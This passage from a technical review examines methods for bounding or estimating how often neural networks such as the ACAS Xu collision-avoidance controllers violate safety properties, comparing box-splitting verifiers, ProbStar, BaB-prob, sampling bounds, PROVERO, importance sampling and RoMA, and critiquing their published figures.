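mass of the violating pieces ≤ violation probability ≤ 1 − mass of the compliant pieces,

and the gap between the two limits is the mass of the undecided pieces.

Changing the density in this example required no new call to the verifier, because a proof about a box holds for any input distribution. Engineers who revise their traffic data can therefore keep the boxes and recalculate only the masses. The new limits are still valid, but the gap between them may be wide if the revised distribution puts a lot of traffic in the undecided boxes.

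### Following the linear pieces of the network

One way to divide the input space is to find regions where no ReLU unit switches between active and inactive, so that the network is linear within each region. SpaceScanner (Converse, Filieri, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2020) divides the space into polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes SpaceScanner's method as concolic execution, a term that blends "concrete" and "symbolic". Concolic execution runs the network on an actual input, records which units are active, and derives the conditions under which the same units stay active. For a ReLU network, those conditions are linear inequalities, so they define a polytope. The violating inputs inside it form a smaller polytope, and integrating the input density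 over this smaller polytope gives its probability mass.

The main weakness of this approach is the large number of such regions. Most of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations for an ACAS Xu network never occur, but many do. Boetius and colleagues report that SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on average for a study of how robust an ACAS Xu network is to random disturbances. They use the same study to test their own faster method.

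ProbStar, published by Tran and colleagues in 2023 and used in the tool StarV, also follows the linear pieces but carries a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It represents the set as a "star", which is a center point plus a weighted sum of a few directions, with linear limits on the weights. In a probabilistic star, the weights are random variables with a bell-curve distribution. A layer's multiplications and additions change only the center and the directions. At a ReLU unit whose sum could have either sign, the program splits the star in two, requiring the sum to be negative in one part and positive in the other. Each star that reaches the output describes one piece of the network's behavior exactly, and the probability of that piece is the probability that the star's weights satisfy all the accumulated conditions.

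The number of stars grows as they pass through the layers, so in practice ProbStar drops those with a very small probability. The total probability of the dropped stars becomes the gap between its lower and upper limits. In tests by Li and colleagues, whose own method competes with it, ProbStar dropped stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵. It took 145 to 747 seconds for each of nine ACAS Xu networks, and the gaps ranged from 4.6 to 12 percentage points. ProbStar requires ReLU units, because other kinds of units have no linear pieces to follow.

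### Cutting the input space into boxes

Boetius and colleagues also use boxes, but they replace the exact verifier with a check that needs much less computation. Their program, ProbabilisticVerification (PV), computes limits on the network's output for a whole box at once. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. Suppose two hidden units both pass on an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic keeps only each unit's range, so it puts the output between −1 and 1. If the program halves the box to inputs between 0 and 0.5, the output range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5.

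A check like this can fail to decide a box that an exact verifier could. But smaller boxes give tighter limits, and a graphics processor can check thousands of boxes at once. PV normally uses a tighter version called CROWN, which bounds each unit from above and below by linear functions of the inputs. In the example, both units equal x, so the two functions cancel and CROWN finds the correct output of 0 immediately.

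PV starts with one box for the entire input space and the trivial limits 0 and 1. In every round, it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability mass, since settling those would narrow the gap between the limits most. It uses CROWN to prove that some of these boxes contain no violations and that others contain only violations. PV adjusts the two limits by the masses of the settled boxes, splits each remaining box in two and repeats. It can split a box by halving its longest side, but a more effective rule uses fast interval arithmetic to evaluate a cut along each variable and chooses the one with the largest estimated improvement.

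The limits are valid after every round, so a user can stop once the limits are tight enough to answer their question. If an engineer only wants to know whether the violation probability is below 5%, an upper limit of 4% is enough. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the gap between the limits eventually shrinks to zero if the cutting rule is suitable and inputs have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary. PV completed the ACAS Xu robustness study in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

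PV can only use distributions for which a formula gives the probability that an input falls in a box. These include standard distributions over independent variables, mixtures of such distributions, and Bayesian networks, which describe how one variable depends on others. Correlated bell-curve noise has no such formula, so Boetius and colleagues start with independent noise and add a linear layer at the front of the network to create the correlations. If a precondition isn't a box, PV bounds the probability that an input satisfies the precondition and is also a violation, then divides by the probability that it satisfies the precondition. Like Reluplex, PV calculates with rounded numbers. Boetius and colleagues note that their program does not yet account for the rounding errors, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the algorithm with exact arithmetic.

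### Placing the cuts near the boundary

Halving a box does not account for where the boundary lies. A cut just beside the boundary leaves one piece entirely on one side and another that contains inputs from both sides. If the cut is far from the boundary, it can add unnecessary computation by dividing inputs that CROWN could have resolved together. Li and colleagues use random samples to find better cuts.

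Their program takes the undecided box with the highest mass, draws points inside it and runs the network on them. If it finds both compliant and violating points, it draws more and tends to keep those whose outputs are close to the boundary between the two. It then fits a regression tree, a standard statistical model that makes predictions by repeatedly cutting the data along one variable at a time. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary, and its final pieces become the new boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls and check with CROWN. The samples only influence where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can slow the program down but cannot make the probability bounds wrong.

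The method works only with bell-curve input distributions. If the variables are independent, the mass of a hull is the product of the masses along each side:

P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ [erf((b − μ)/(σ√2)) − erf((a − μ)/(σ√2))],

where μ is the mean of the variable, σ its standard deviation, and erf the error function, which any mathematical software can compute. For correlated variables, the program turns the hulls to line up with the distribution.

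On the nine ACAS Xu networks that Li and colleagues tested, the upper and lower bounds are 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart, and the running times range from 47 to 386 seconds. The following table gives the bounds for four of these networks on the probability of violating property 2 with noise around a fixed input, together with ProbStar's bounds for the same task.

| Network | Hulls | Time | ProbStar | Time |
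|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,2 | 0.84% to 7.59% | 241 s | 1.96% to 10.75% | 430 s |
| 3,1 | 2.79% to 7.67% | 190 s | 3.05% to 8.61% | 274 s |
| 4,1 | 0.005% to 3.83% | 155 s | 0.10% to 8.50% | 347 s |
| 5,3 | 0% to 2.66% | 81 s | 0% to 4.60% | 145 s |

The hulls leave a smaller gap between the limits on every network, as Li and colleagues emphasize. However, ProbStar proves a higher minimum violation probability on eight of the nine, so it finds more of the violating inputs. Since both pairs of limits are meant to hold with certainty, an engineer could combine the higher minimum with the lower maximum. For network 4,1, that would give a range from 0.10% to 3.83%. The hulls were faster partly because they ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar cannot use. Without parallel computing for either method, ProbStar still took two to 23 times as long, depending on the network.

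The gaps remain wide because Li and colleagues relaxed the stopping rule in their experiments. As they describe it, the algorithm continues until the total mass of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, it stopped once no single undecided box had a mass above 10⁻⁵. The gap of 6.75 percentage points for network 2,2 must therefore consist of at least 6,750 undecided boxes.

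Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound, the family of methods that includes PV, ran for more than two hours on each of these networks without finishing. This is weak evidence of how PV would perform, because their version of branch and bound always halves the longest side of the box, which is the simplest possible rule. They also tuned their own program beforehand by trying 250 settings on one of the nine networks.

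### Splitting units instead of inputs

Boxes work for a handful of inputs but not for images, because halving each variable once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a picture with 784 pixels. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits the problem inside the network. Like Reluplex, the method picks a ReLU unit whose state is undetermined and creates one branch with the unit active and one with it inactive. CROWN-like methods then compute linear functions of the input that bound the network's output and the sums in the units already split.

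The probability that an input falls in a given branch and is compliant lies between two limits, each of which is the probability that an input satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The lower limit uses the pessimistic linear functions, and the upper limit uses the optimistic ones. Adding up the limits over all branches gives limits for the whole problem. The program always continues with the branch that has the widest gap between its limits, and a branch has no gap once every unit in it has a fixed sign. A network has a finite number of units, so the process must end, although it could in principle take an enormous number of branches.

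The order of the splits matters a lot. One version of the program starts with the first hidden layer, where each sum is an exact linear function of the input and a split introduces no new error. This version works best on ordinary layered networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over an image and can have tens of thousands of units. For these, a version that scores units by how much a split should improve the output limits needs up to a hundred times fewer splits.

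The last step requires the probability that a random input satisfies a long list of linear inequalities, which has no simple formula and is slow to compute for hundreds of input variables. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. The published results are therefore confidence bounds, although BaB-prob offers a guaranteed bound in theory.

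The local robustness tests check whether a correct answer stays the same under slight Gaussian noise with a probability of at least 95%. Each problem has a two-minute time limit. On the ACAS Xu networks, BaB-prob settled only 48% of the problems, in an average of about 64 seconds, while PV settled 92% in an average of 15 seconds. These networks have just five inputs, so dividing the input space into boxes, as PV does, is much easier than splitting on their 300 units, as BaB-prob does. BaB-prob does better on images. On a network that reads handwritten digits and has six hidden layers of 256 units, it settled all 30 problems, while PV settled seven.

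### How far these methods reach

The number of inputs is the main limit for every method that uses boxes. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary, and narrowing the gap means making them smaller. With five inputs the boundary has four dimensions, so halving the width of the boxes multiplies their number by roughly 2⁴, or 16. With nine inputs, the factor is 256. By this rough estimate, reducing the gap from 5 percentage points to 0.005 percentage points for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, would take about 10¹² times as many boxes. Gaps of a few percentage points are therefore partly due to this growth, not only to stopping the computation early. Placing the cuts better postpones the problem but doesn't remove it.

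The effect appeared when Li and colleagues applied their hulls to rocket-landing networks with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units each. The program took less than 35 seconds, but its bounds on the violation probability were 8 to 65 percentage points apart. ProbStar's bounds were 36 to 83 points apart. Both programs ignored pieces with a mass below 10⁻³, a hundred times the cutoff used for ACAS Xu, so longer runs with a lower cutoff could have narrowed the gaps somewhat.

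Network size is the next obstacle. The largest fully connected networks in Wang and Tsiotras's 2025 paper have ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, over thirty times as many units as an ACAS Xu network, and up to 3,072 inputs. BaB-prob settled all 30 problems for a network of this size trained on small color photographs, but only 17 of 30 for one trained on handwritten digits. These successes depend on the noise being slight. PROVEN, an older method that computes linear bounds once without splitting, settled half of the photograph problems in a twentieth of a second each. The largest networks in Li and colleagues' 2026 paper are the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units. But Li and colleagues compute a range for the probability, whereas Wang and Tsiotras only determine whether it is above or below 95%, which can be far easier.

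The form of the distribution is a third restriction, perhaps the most awkward one for aviation. ProbStar and the hulls need bell-curve noise, which suits sensor errors but not the traffic that a drone meets over a year of flying. PV comes closest to accepting an operational profile. It allows mixtures, such as the sum of bumps that Zhao and colleagues used, with one bump per data point, as long as there is a formula for the probability that each bump assigns to a box. But each box would then require one calculation per bump, so a profile based on a million recorded encounters would need a million calculations for each of the many thousands of boxes.

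## Estimating the probability from samples

Random sampling avoids most of these restrictions. An engineer draws inputs from the chosen distribution, runs the network on each one and counts the violations. Nobody has to calculate the probability mass of a box, so the engineer can use a profile based on a million recorded encounters. The program picks a record at random, adds a little noise and runs the network on the result. This works even if the engineer cannot see the network's weights. However, the engineer gets a confidence bound instead of a guaranteed one, and very small probabilities require enormous samples.

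### What 99% confidence means

Suppose that the violation probability is p and the engineer draws N inputs independently. Each input complies with probability 1 − p, so all of them comply with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were 0.1%, a run of 4,603 inputs would contain no violation only 1% of the time. An engineer who sees no violation in 4,603 inputs can therefore claim, with 99% confidence, that p is below 0.1%. For any other target,

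(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.01, so N ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 ÷ p.

The last step works because ln(0.01) is about −4.6 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

The 99% applies to the test procedure, not to a particular network. If 1,000 networks with a violation probability of 0.1% were tested this way, about ten would pass. The chance that a network that passed is one of these bad ones depends on how many bad networks were tested, which can't be determined from the samples. Repeating the test until a network passes also invalidates the guarantee. A developer who tests one of these bad networks 100 times, with fresh samples each time, has a 63% chance of at least one pass.

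A sample that contains violations still gives an upper limit on p. With one violation among N inputs, the 99% upper limit is about 6.6/N, and with two it is about 8.4/N. An engineer who wants to show that p is below some limit L, even if one violation occurs, therefore has to plan for about 6.6/L samples from the start.

### Two formulas for the sample size

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It limits how far the average of independent values can stray from its expected value, provided that every value lies in a fixed range. If a violation counts as 1 and a compliant input as 0, the range is 0 to 1, and the average is the share of violations in the sample. The inequality then becomes

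P(true probability − sample share ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²).

Setting the right side to 0.01 gives N = ln(100) ÷ (2t²), or about 2.3/t². Showing that the probability is below p requires a margin t no larger than p, even if the sample contains no violations, so it takes at least 2.3/p² samples.

| Upper limit to establish with 99% confidence | Samples, if none is a violation (4.6/p) | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality (2.3/p²) |
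|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| one in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| one in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, so a million runs per second is a realistic speed. At that speed, 4.6 billion runs take 77 minutes, while 2.3 billion billion take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires the larger number because it has to hold for every possible p, including one half, where the number of violations varies most from sample to sample. The bound is no tighter when p is small, even though the count of a rare event varies little.

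Hoeffding's inequality is good enough when violations are common. The random-path counter CountingProVe bounded the violation rate of network 2,2 for property 2 between 1.06% and 4.81% with 99% confidence, and took about four hours per network. By the two-sided Hoeffding bound, 100,000 random inputs would give the rate to within about half a percentage point at the same confidence, in a fraction of a second. A verifier is still better when violations are extremely rare, because it can find one that a sample of any practical size would miss, or prove that none exists.

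The choice of formula matters just as much in published tools. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) offers two ways to check, with 99.9% confidence, that a network's output stays within given limits at least 99.9% of the time. The first uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that covers the whole distribution of a score at once, and requires 3,800,452 samples. The second, scenario optimization, checks whether the worst score in the sample is within the limits and requires 12,510. Even this is more than necessary. The check can wrongly pass a network only if all N samples miss the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which happens with probability 0.999^N, so 6,905 samples are enough for 99.9% confidence.

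Each sample can also be a simulation of a whole aircraft instead of one run of a network. In another test by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, a camera under the wing of a simulated Cessna feeds a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline. The aircraft starts 5 meters off the line and, after taxiing 100 meters with noise in the camera image, should be within 1 meter of it with a probability of at least 90%. It failed this requirement in a test of 381 runs. To meet it, the tolerance would have to be 1.9 meters according to one of the two methods and 2.25 meters according to the other. The smaller figure has a weaker guarantee because it relies on a probability that 381 runs determine only to within 10 percentage points, so the true probability could be 80% when the measured one is 90%. The 381 runs took two hours, and at that speed 4.6 billion runs would take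 about 2,800 years.

Sampling can also tighten a verifier's bounds. Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are far too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which it puts the output between −56 and 32, although the true range is −33 to 18.9. The paper's method runs random inputs through the network, records the lowest and highest value at each hidden unit, and gives these narrower ranges to a CROWN-like verifier. By the same reasoning as above, the probability that more than a fraction f of all inputs give a value below the lowest one recorded is at most (1 − f)^N. This doesn't limit how far below it those values fall, so the method adds a bound from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It certified disturbances up to 3.62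 times as large as ordinary verifiers could, with at least 99% confidence. However, the bounds are no longer guaranteed, as CROWN's are, and hold only with a stated confidence.

### Stopping early when the answer is clear

An engineer may only need to know whether the violation probability is below a threshold θ. If the true value is far from θ, a small sample can be enough to tell. Baluta and colleagues built a tool called PROVERO on this idea. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tool returns "yes" if the violation probability is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

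The tool runs a series of tests, each of which distinguishes a low value θ₁ from a higher value θ₂. One such test requires

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

samples, where δ′ is the error probability allowed for that test. Wide intervals need few samples, so PROVERO starts with the widest intervals on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test gives a clear answer. If none does, it runs a final test between θ and θ + η. To keep the total probability of error below δ, it divides δ among all the tests it might have to run.

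Suppose the threshold is 10%, the tolerance 0.1% and the true probability 30%. By the standard formula N = 12 ln(1/δ)/η², estimating the probability to the required precision with 99% confidence would take over 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues calculate that running these samples through a large image network would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to return "no".

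Baluta and colleagues tested the local robustness of 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. PROVERO reached a definite answer for at least 95% of the test images within its time limits of 10 minutes for small networks and 33 minutes for large ones. ERAN, a verifier that gives yes-or-no proofs, timed out on all five large networks. On the small ones, it was inconclusive for more than half the images once the disturbance exceeded 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1%, PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the estimation formula requires.

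That ratio overstates the benefit of stopping early, because the estimation formula does not depend on the threshold. By Baluta and colleagues' formula, one direct test between 0.01% and 0.11% would need only about 19,000 samples. The series of tests saves samples when the threshold is much larger than the tolerance and the true probability is far from both. Because of the tolerance, a "yes" with these settings only rules out probabilities above 0.11%, eleven times the threshold.

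No stopping rule can reduce the number of samples far below 4.6/p. If a network violates a rule on one in a billion inputs, a sample of a million random inputs will contain no violations 99.9% of the time. The results are then identical to those of a network that never violates the rule, so a method that uses only independent draws from the input distribution, and records only whether each one is a violation, can't tell the two networks apart. A method that needs fewer samples must use other information, such as how close each input came to a violation, where violations are likely to be, or the shape of the score distribution.

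### Steering the samples towards violations

Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, uses closeness. Their function s(x) reaches zero where violations begin, so a value just below zero means that the network almost broke the rule. The method replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_k < 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_k).

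The program might begin with 1,000 random inputs and set the first level of s so that a tenth of them reach it. It discards the rest and copies the ones it kept until it has 1,000 inputs again. Then it moves each copy in a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the level. With a suitable rule for accepting steps, the copies spread out over the region above the level in proportion to the input distribution. The program then sets the next level and repeats. If a tenth of the inputs reach each level and those that reach the ninth are all violations, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 100 steps per copy, this takes fewer than a million runs of the network.

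Higher values of s may not lead towards the violations. A small pocket of violations may lie among inputs with very low scores, while scores elsewhere rise to a peak just below zero. The survivors then gather around that peak, and the estimate is far too low or zero. The copies also descend from a few ancestors, so they aren't independent and the sample-size formulas above don't apply. Baluta and colleagues point out that Webb and colleagues' method, unlike PROVERO, does not let the user specify a confidence level.

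Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that favors regions where violations are suspected, rather than from the real input density p. It corrects for this by giving each violation x the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose that one input in a million falls in a certain corner of the input space, and that the network breaks the rule on half of the inputs there, so the violation probability is one in two million. The program draws 500 inputs from the corner and 500 from the ordinary distribution. Inputs from the corner are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in reality, so each gets a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 250 of them are violations, so the estimate is about 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000, or one in two million, which matches the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need two million inputs on average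 to find one violation.

Now suppose there is a second, unknown violating pocket that receives one input in 10,000. The 500 ordinary draws miss it about 95% of the time, and the estimate is then 200 times too low, though nothing in the results indicates a problem. If one draw hits the pocket, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, object to importance sampling because a few samples with large weights can distort the result in this way. They apply the same criticism to Webb and colleagues' method, although it uses multilevel splitting, which gives every surviving input the same weight.

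A constraint solver can find the suspicious regions automatically. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) describes a method called SYMPAIS, which starts with the conditions under which a program reaches a given state, written as equations and inequalities. A solver finds one or more inputs that satisfy these conditions. From there, 100 random walks explore the region of solutions, visiting each part in proportion to its probability. At each step, SYMPAIS draws five samples from a bell curve around each walk's position and weights them as above. SYMPAIS needs only the density of the input distribution at a point, so it can handle correlated inputs, which many of the box methods cannot.

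On a problem with eight input variables and a spherical target region, SYMPAIS matched the final accuracy of plain sampling with less than 5% of the samples. Luo and colleagues also tested it on a small ACAS Xu network, with one hidden layer of five units instead of the usual six layers of 50. They estimated the probabilities of six of the 32 possible patterns of active and inactive units, and SYMPAIS was more accurate than plain sampling when both used a million samples. However, this test did not measure the probability of unsafe outputs. Each pattern corresponds to a single convex region, which random walks can explore easily, whereas the inputs that cause violations in a full-size network may be scattered over a great many such regions. Luo and colleagues warn that importance sampling can be dangerous if q misses one of these regions, so SYMPAIS tries to start its walks from solutions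 that are far apart.

Luo and colleagues compare SYMPAIS with an older tool, qCoral, that divides the input space into boxes and samples only from the undecided ones. This method would also suit the ACAS Xu networks. For network 2,2, Li and colleagues proved that the violation probability under sensor noise lies between 0.84% and 7.59%, so the undecided boxes have a total probability of 6.75%. By Hoeffding's inequality, drawing 10,000 samples from those boxes alone would give an estimate accurate to within about 0.11 percentage points, with 99% confidence. Drawing the same number from all inputs would give an estimate accurate to within about 1.6 points.

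### Reading the probability off a fitted curve

Levy and Katz propose Robustness Measurement and Assessment (RoMA) to estimate a failure probability that engineers can use in a safety analysis, as is done for jet engines. They cite the aircraft certification limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. Since violations may be too rare to appear in a sample, RoMA measures how close the sample came to a violation and extrapolates. This extrapolation relies on an assumption about the distribution of the scores.

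RoMA measures local robustness, so it starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph. It makes about 1,000 copies with small random disturbances, runs the network on each, and records each copy's highest score for any wrong class. A copy counts as a failure if this score exceeds a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 60%. They leave out wrong answers with lower scores because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when the classifier is unsure. RoMA then tests whether the scores fit a normal distribution. If they do, it computes their mean and standard deviation and estimates the probability of failure as the share of the corresponding normal distribution above the threshold.

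In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

Most scores don't fit a normal curve. RoMA then applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces every score x with

(x^λ − 1) ÷ λ, or ln(x) if λ = 0.

Standard software chooses the transformation's parameter, λ, so that the transformed scores look as normal as possible. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so a score is above the threshold exactly when its transformed value is above the transformed threshold. In one example, with λ = 0.534, the transformed threshold is 3.71 standard deviations above the mean. A draw from a normal distribution exceeds that level about once in 10,000 times.

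Levy and Katz tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, using the VGG16 image network. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. In the main experiment, RoMA returned a result for 90.48% of the images, in 37 minutes. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Further experiments showed that robustness falls as the disturbances grow and rises with more training, which Levy and Katz say agrees with Webb and colleagues' earlier results.

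These probabilities are not especially small. With 1,000 images per class and 1,000 disturbed copies of each, the program had already run the network on a million disturbed images per class. It could have estimated the average probability for each class by counting failures, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

The normality test also proves less than Levy and Katz claim. They write that it guarantees the soundness of the scores because RoMA never treats an abnormal distribution as normal, but the test can only detect deviations that appear in the sample. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve except that, once in 10,000 disturbances, the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 contains no such case 90% of the time. The test then has nothing to detect, and the fitted curve may give a failure probability far below one in 10,000. RoMA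 also does not account for chance errors in the mean and standard deviation, so it produces a single estimate, not a confidence bound.

If the scores still don't look normal after the transformation, RoMA stops and returns "Fail". Levy and Katz found that this happens more often when the disturbances are very small or very large. They suspect that tiny disturbances leave the scores almost unchanged, while huge ones spread them almost evenly. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes RoMA as a tool for certifying AI systems, acknowledges that the assumption of normality doesn't hold for all kinds of input. Its example is language models that receive text with random typing errors.

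A "Fail" result doesn't show whether the input is safe, but leaving out such inputs can bias an average. In the main experiment, the class averages can only include images for which RoMA returned a score. If the network failed on every disturbed copy of the remaining 9.52% of images, the overall failure probability would be about 11% instead of 1.6%. This is the most extreme case, but the published averages are consistent with it.

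Levy and Katz suggest that users can sometimes overcome a failed normality test by drawing a larger sample or testing a different input. Testing a different input doesn't estimate the failure probability for the original one. A larger sample generally makes a normality test more sensitive, so it may turn a pass into a failure as well as the reverse. It is safer to use the samples already drawn. If the network fails on none of the 1,000 disturbed copies, its failure probability is below 0.46% with 99% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

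### Averaging over a class of images

RoMA's result applies only to the surroundings of one input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole class. The tool draws a sample of images from the class, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that this average differs from the true average for the class by more than a chosen margin.

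For the airplane class, the tool used 100 photographs of Airbus A320-200s, in the air or on the ground, and a network with about 800,000 weights. The average robustness was 99.91%, the highest of the ten classes. Levy and colleagues put the probability of an error of more than 5 percentage points at less than 0.0005%. The calculation took less than 21 minutes per class.

That error probability depends on the range that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. For n independent values between a and b, the inequality is

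P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²/(b−a)²).

A robustness score can lie between 0 and 1. With that range, 100 images and a margin of 0.05, the bound is 2e^(−0.5), or 1.21, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Levy and colleagues instead set the range to five standard deviations on either side of the mean, calculated from the same scores. For the bound to reach 0.0005% for the airplane class, the standard deviation must be about 2 percentage points or less, so the assumed range is at most about 20 points wide.

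Hoeffding's inequality doesn't allow the range to be chosen from the sample, because the range must contain every value that could occur. Suppose that the network is completely unreliable around one airplane picture in 200. A sample of 100 pictures would contain no such picture 61% of the time. The observed scores would then cluster near 100%, and the assumed range would exclude the unreliable cases, which are the ones that matter.

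Levy and colleagues justify the range by assuming that the robustness scores follow a normal distribution. This is hard to reconcile with their figures for ships, where they report an average of 99.52% and an error probability of less than 0.16%. If the true error probability is close to 0.16%, the standard deviation is about 2.7 percentage points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about 43% of the scores above 100%, which is impossible. With the full range from 0 to 1, a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence would require 1,060 images per class.

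Even if the 5-point margin were valid, the airplane result would only show that the average robustness is at least 94.91%, so the failure probability could be as high as 5.09%. Levy and colleagues expected a high score because they had chosen a single type of airliner that also appears in the training data, so the average doesn't apply to airplanes in general. It also excludes ordinary mistakes on undisturbed pictures, because the tool discards images that the network gets wrong. This network misclassifies 6.3% of the standard test images.

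### Agreement with exact counts

Exact counting can sometimes compute the true probability for the ACAS Xu networks, so they can be used to check RoMA's estimates. Levy and Perl describe an earlier comparison in which RoMA's probabilities differed from the exact ones by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. The comparison probably used small input regions or easy properties, since exact counting timed out on all 34 networks that fail property 2.

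Levy and Perl conclude that this accuracy is enough for mission-critical systems. It may be enough for failure probabilities of several percent, but it provides no evidence about probabilities near one in a billion. If "less than 1%" means a difference of less than one percentage point, a method that always returned zero would pass the same check for any network with a failure probability below 1%, whether the network failed once in 200 inputs or once in a billion.

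If the criterion is a relative error of less than 1%, the check is stricter, but only for probabilities large enough to be in the comparison. The same small mistake in the fitted curve causes a much larger relative error further out in the tail. For example, suppose the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate. For a threshold two estimated standard deviations above the mean, the estimated failure probability is 2.3% and the true one is 2.8%. For a threshold six estimated standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is one in a billion and the true probability is 5.5 in a billion.

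That calculation still assumes that the curve is normal even in the far tail. If the fitted curve gives a probability of one in a billion, but the network also makes a sudden, confident error once in a million inputs, the true probability is about a thousand times the estimate, although the two differ by only 0.0001 percentage points. An engineer would again need millions of samples to detect such errors without assuming a shape for the tail.

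## Comparing networks and safety properties

An engineer choosing between two networks only needs to know which has the lower violation probability. A yes-or-no verifier can't tell which is safer if both violate the property, because it returns SAT for both. Marzari and colleagues therefore list model selection first among their reasons for counting violations, because an engineer can rank networks by violation rate and pick the safest. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) repeats the argument.

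The argument holds only if the two numbers concern the same property and the same input distribution and are precise enough to distinguish the networks. A violation by one network must also be as harmful as a violation by the other.

The first premise rules out many comparisons between ACAS Xu networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, but each of the other six applies to only one, so it can't be used to compare networks. The drone also needs all 45 networks, so ranking them could only help engineers decide which to retrain first. Model selection requires at least two candidates for the same job, such as two networks trained on the same table from different random starting weights. The published ACAS Xu figures are still a good test of the precision premise.

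### Intervals too wide for a ranking

The following intervals come from CountingProVe, the random-path counter, and give the violation rate for property 2 with a stated confidence of 99%.

| Network | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 0.45% | 5.01% |
| 2,3 | 1.23% | 4.21% |
| 2,4 | 0.74% | 3.43% |
| 2,5 | 1.67% | 4.10% |
| 2,7 | 2.35% | 5.22% |

All five intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the true rates could be in any order, or all the same. Ranking the networks by one end of the interval doesn't help, because Network 2,1 has the best lower limit of the five but the second-worst upper limit.

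All 34 intervals that Marzari and colleagues publish for property 2 contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so the method had not separated any two networks after about 137 hours of computing. The interval for network 3,3 runs from 0% to 2.54%, but the yes-or-no verifier α-β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that this network has no violations, which ranks it ahead of every network that has one.

Plain sampling can separate some networks whose intervals overlap. Marzari and colleagues ran a million random inputs through network 2,1 in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75% were violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is within 0.16 percentage points of that figure with 99% confidence. It is therefore below the lower limits for networks 2,3, 2,5 and 2,7. Allowing for errors in those three limits, the confidence in all three comparisons together is above 96%. The comparison with network 2,4 remains undecided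 because that network's lower limit is 0.74%.

The same paper's main method searches for safe parts of the region box by box, and it classified 97.47% of the region as safe for network 2,1. Treating the remaining 2.53% as violations would overstate the violation rate more than threefold, because the method left much of it undecided. An engineer who ranked networks by such upper limits would partly be ranking how well the method worked on each one.

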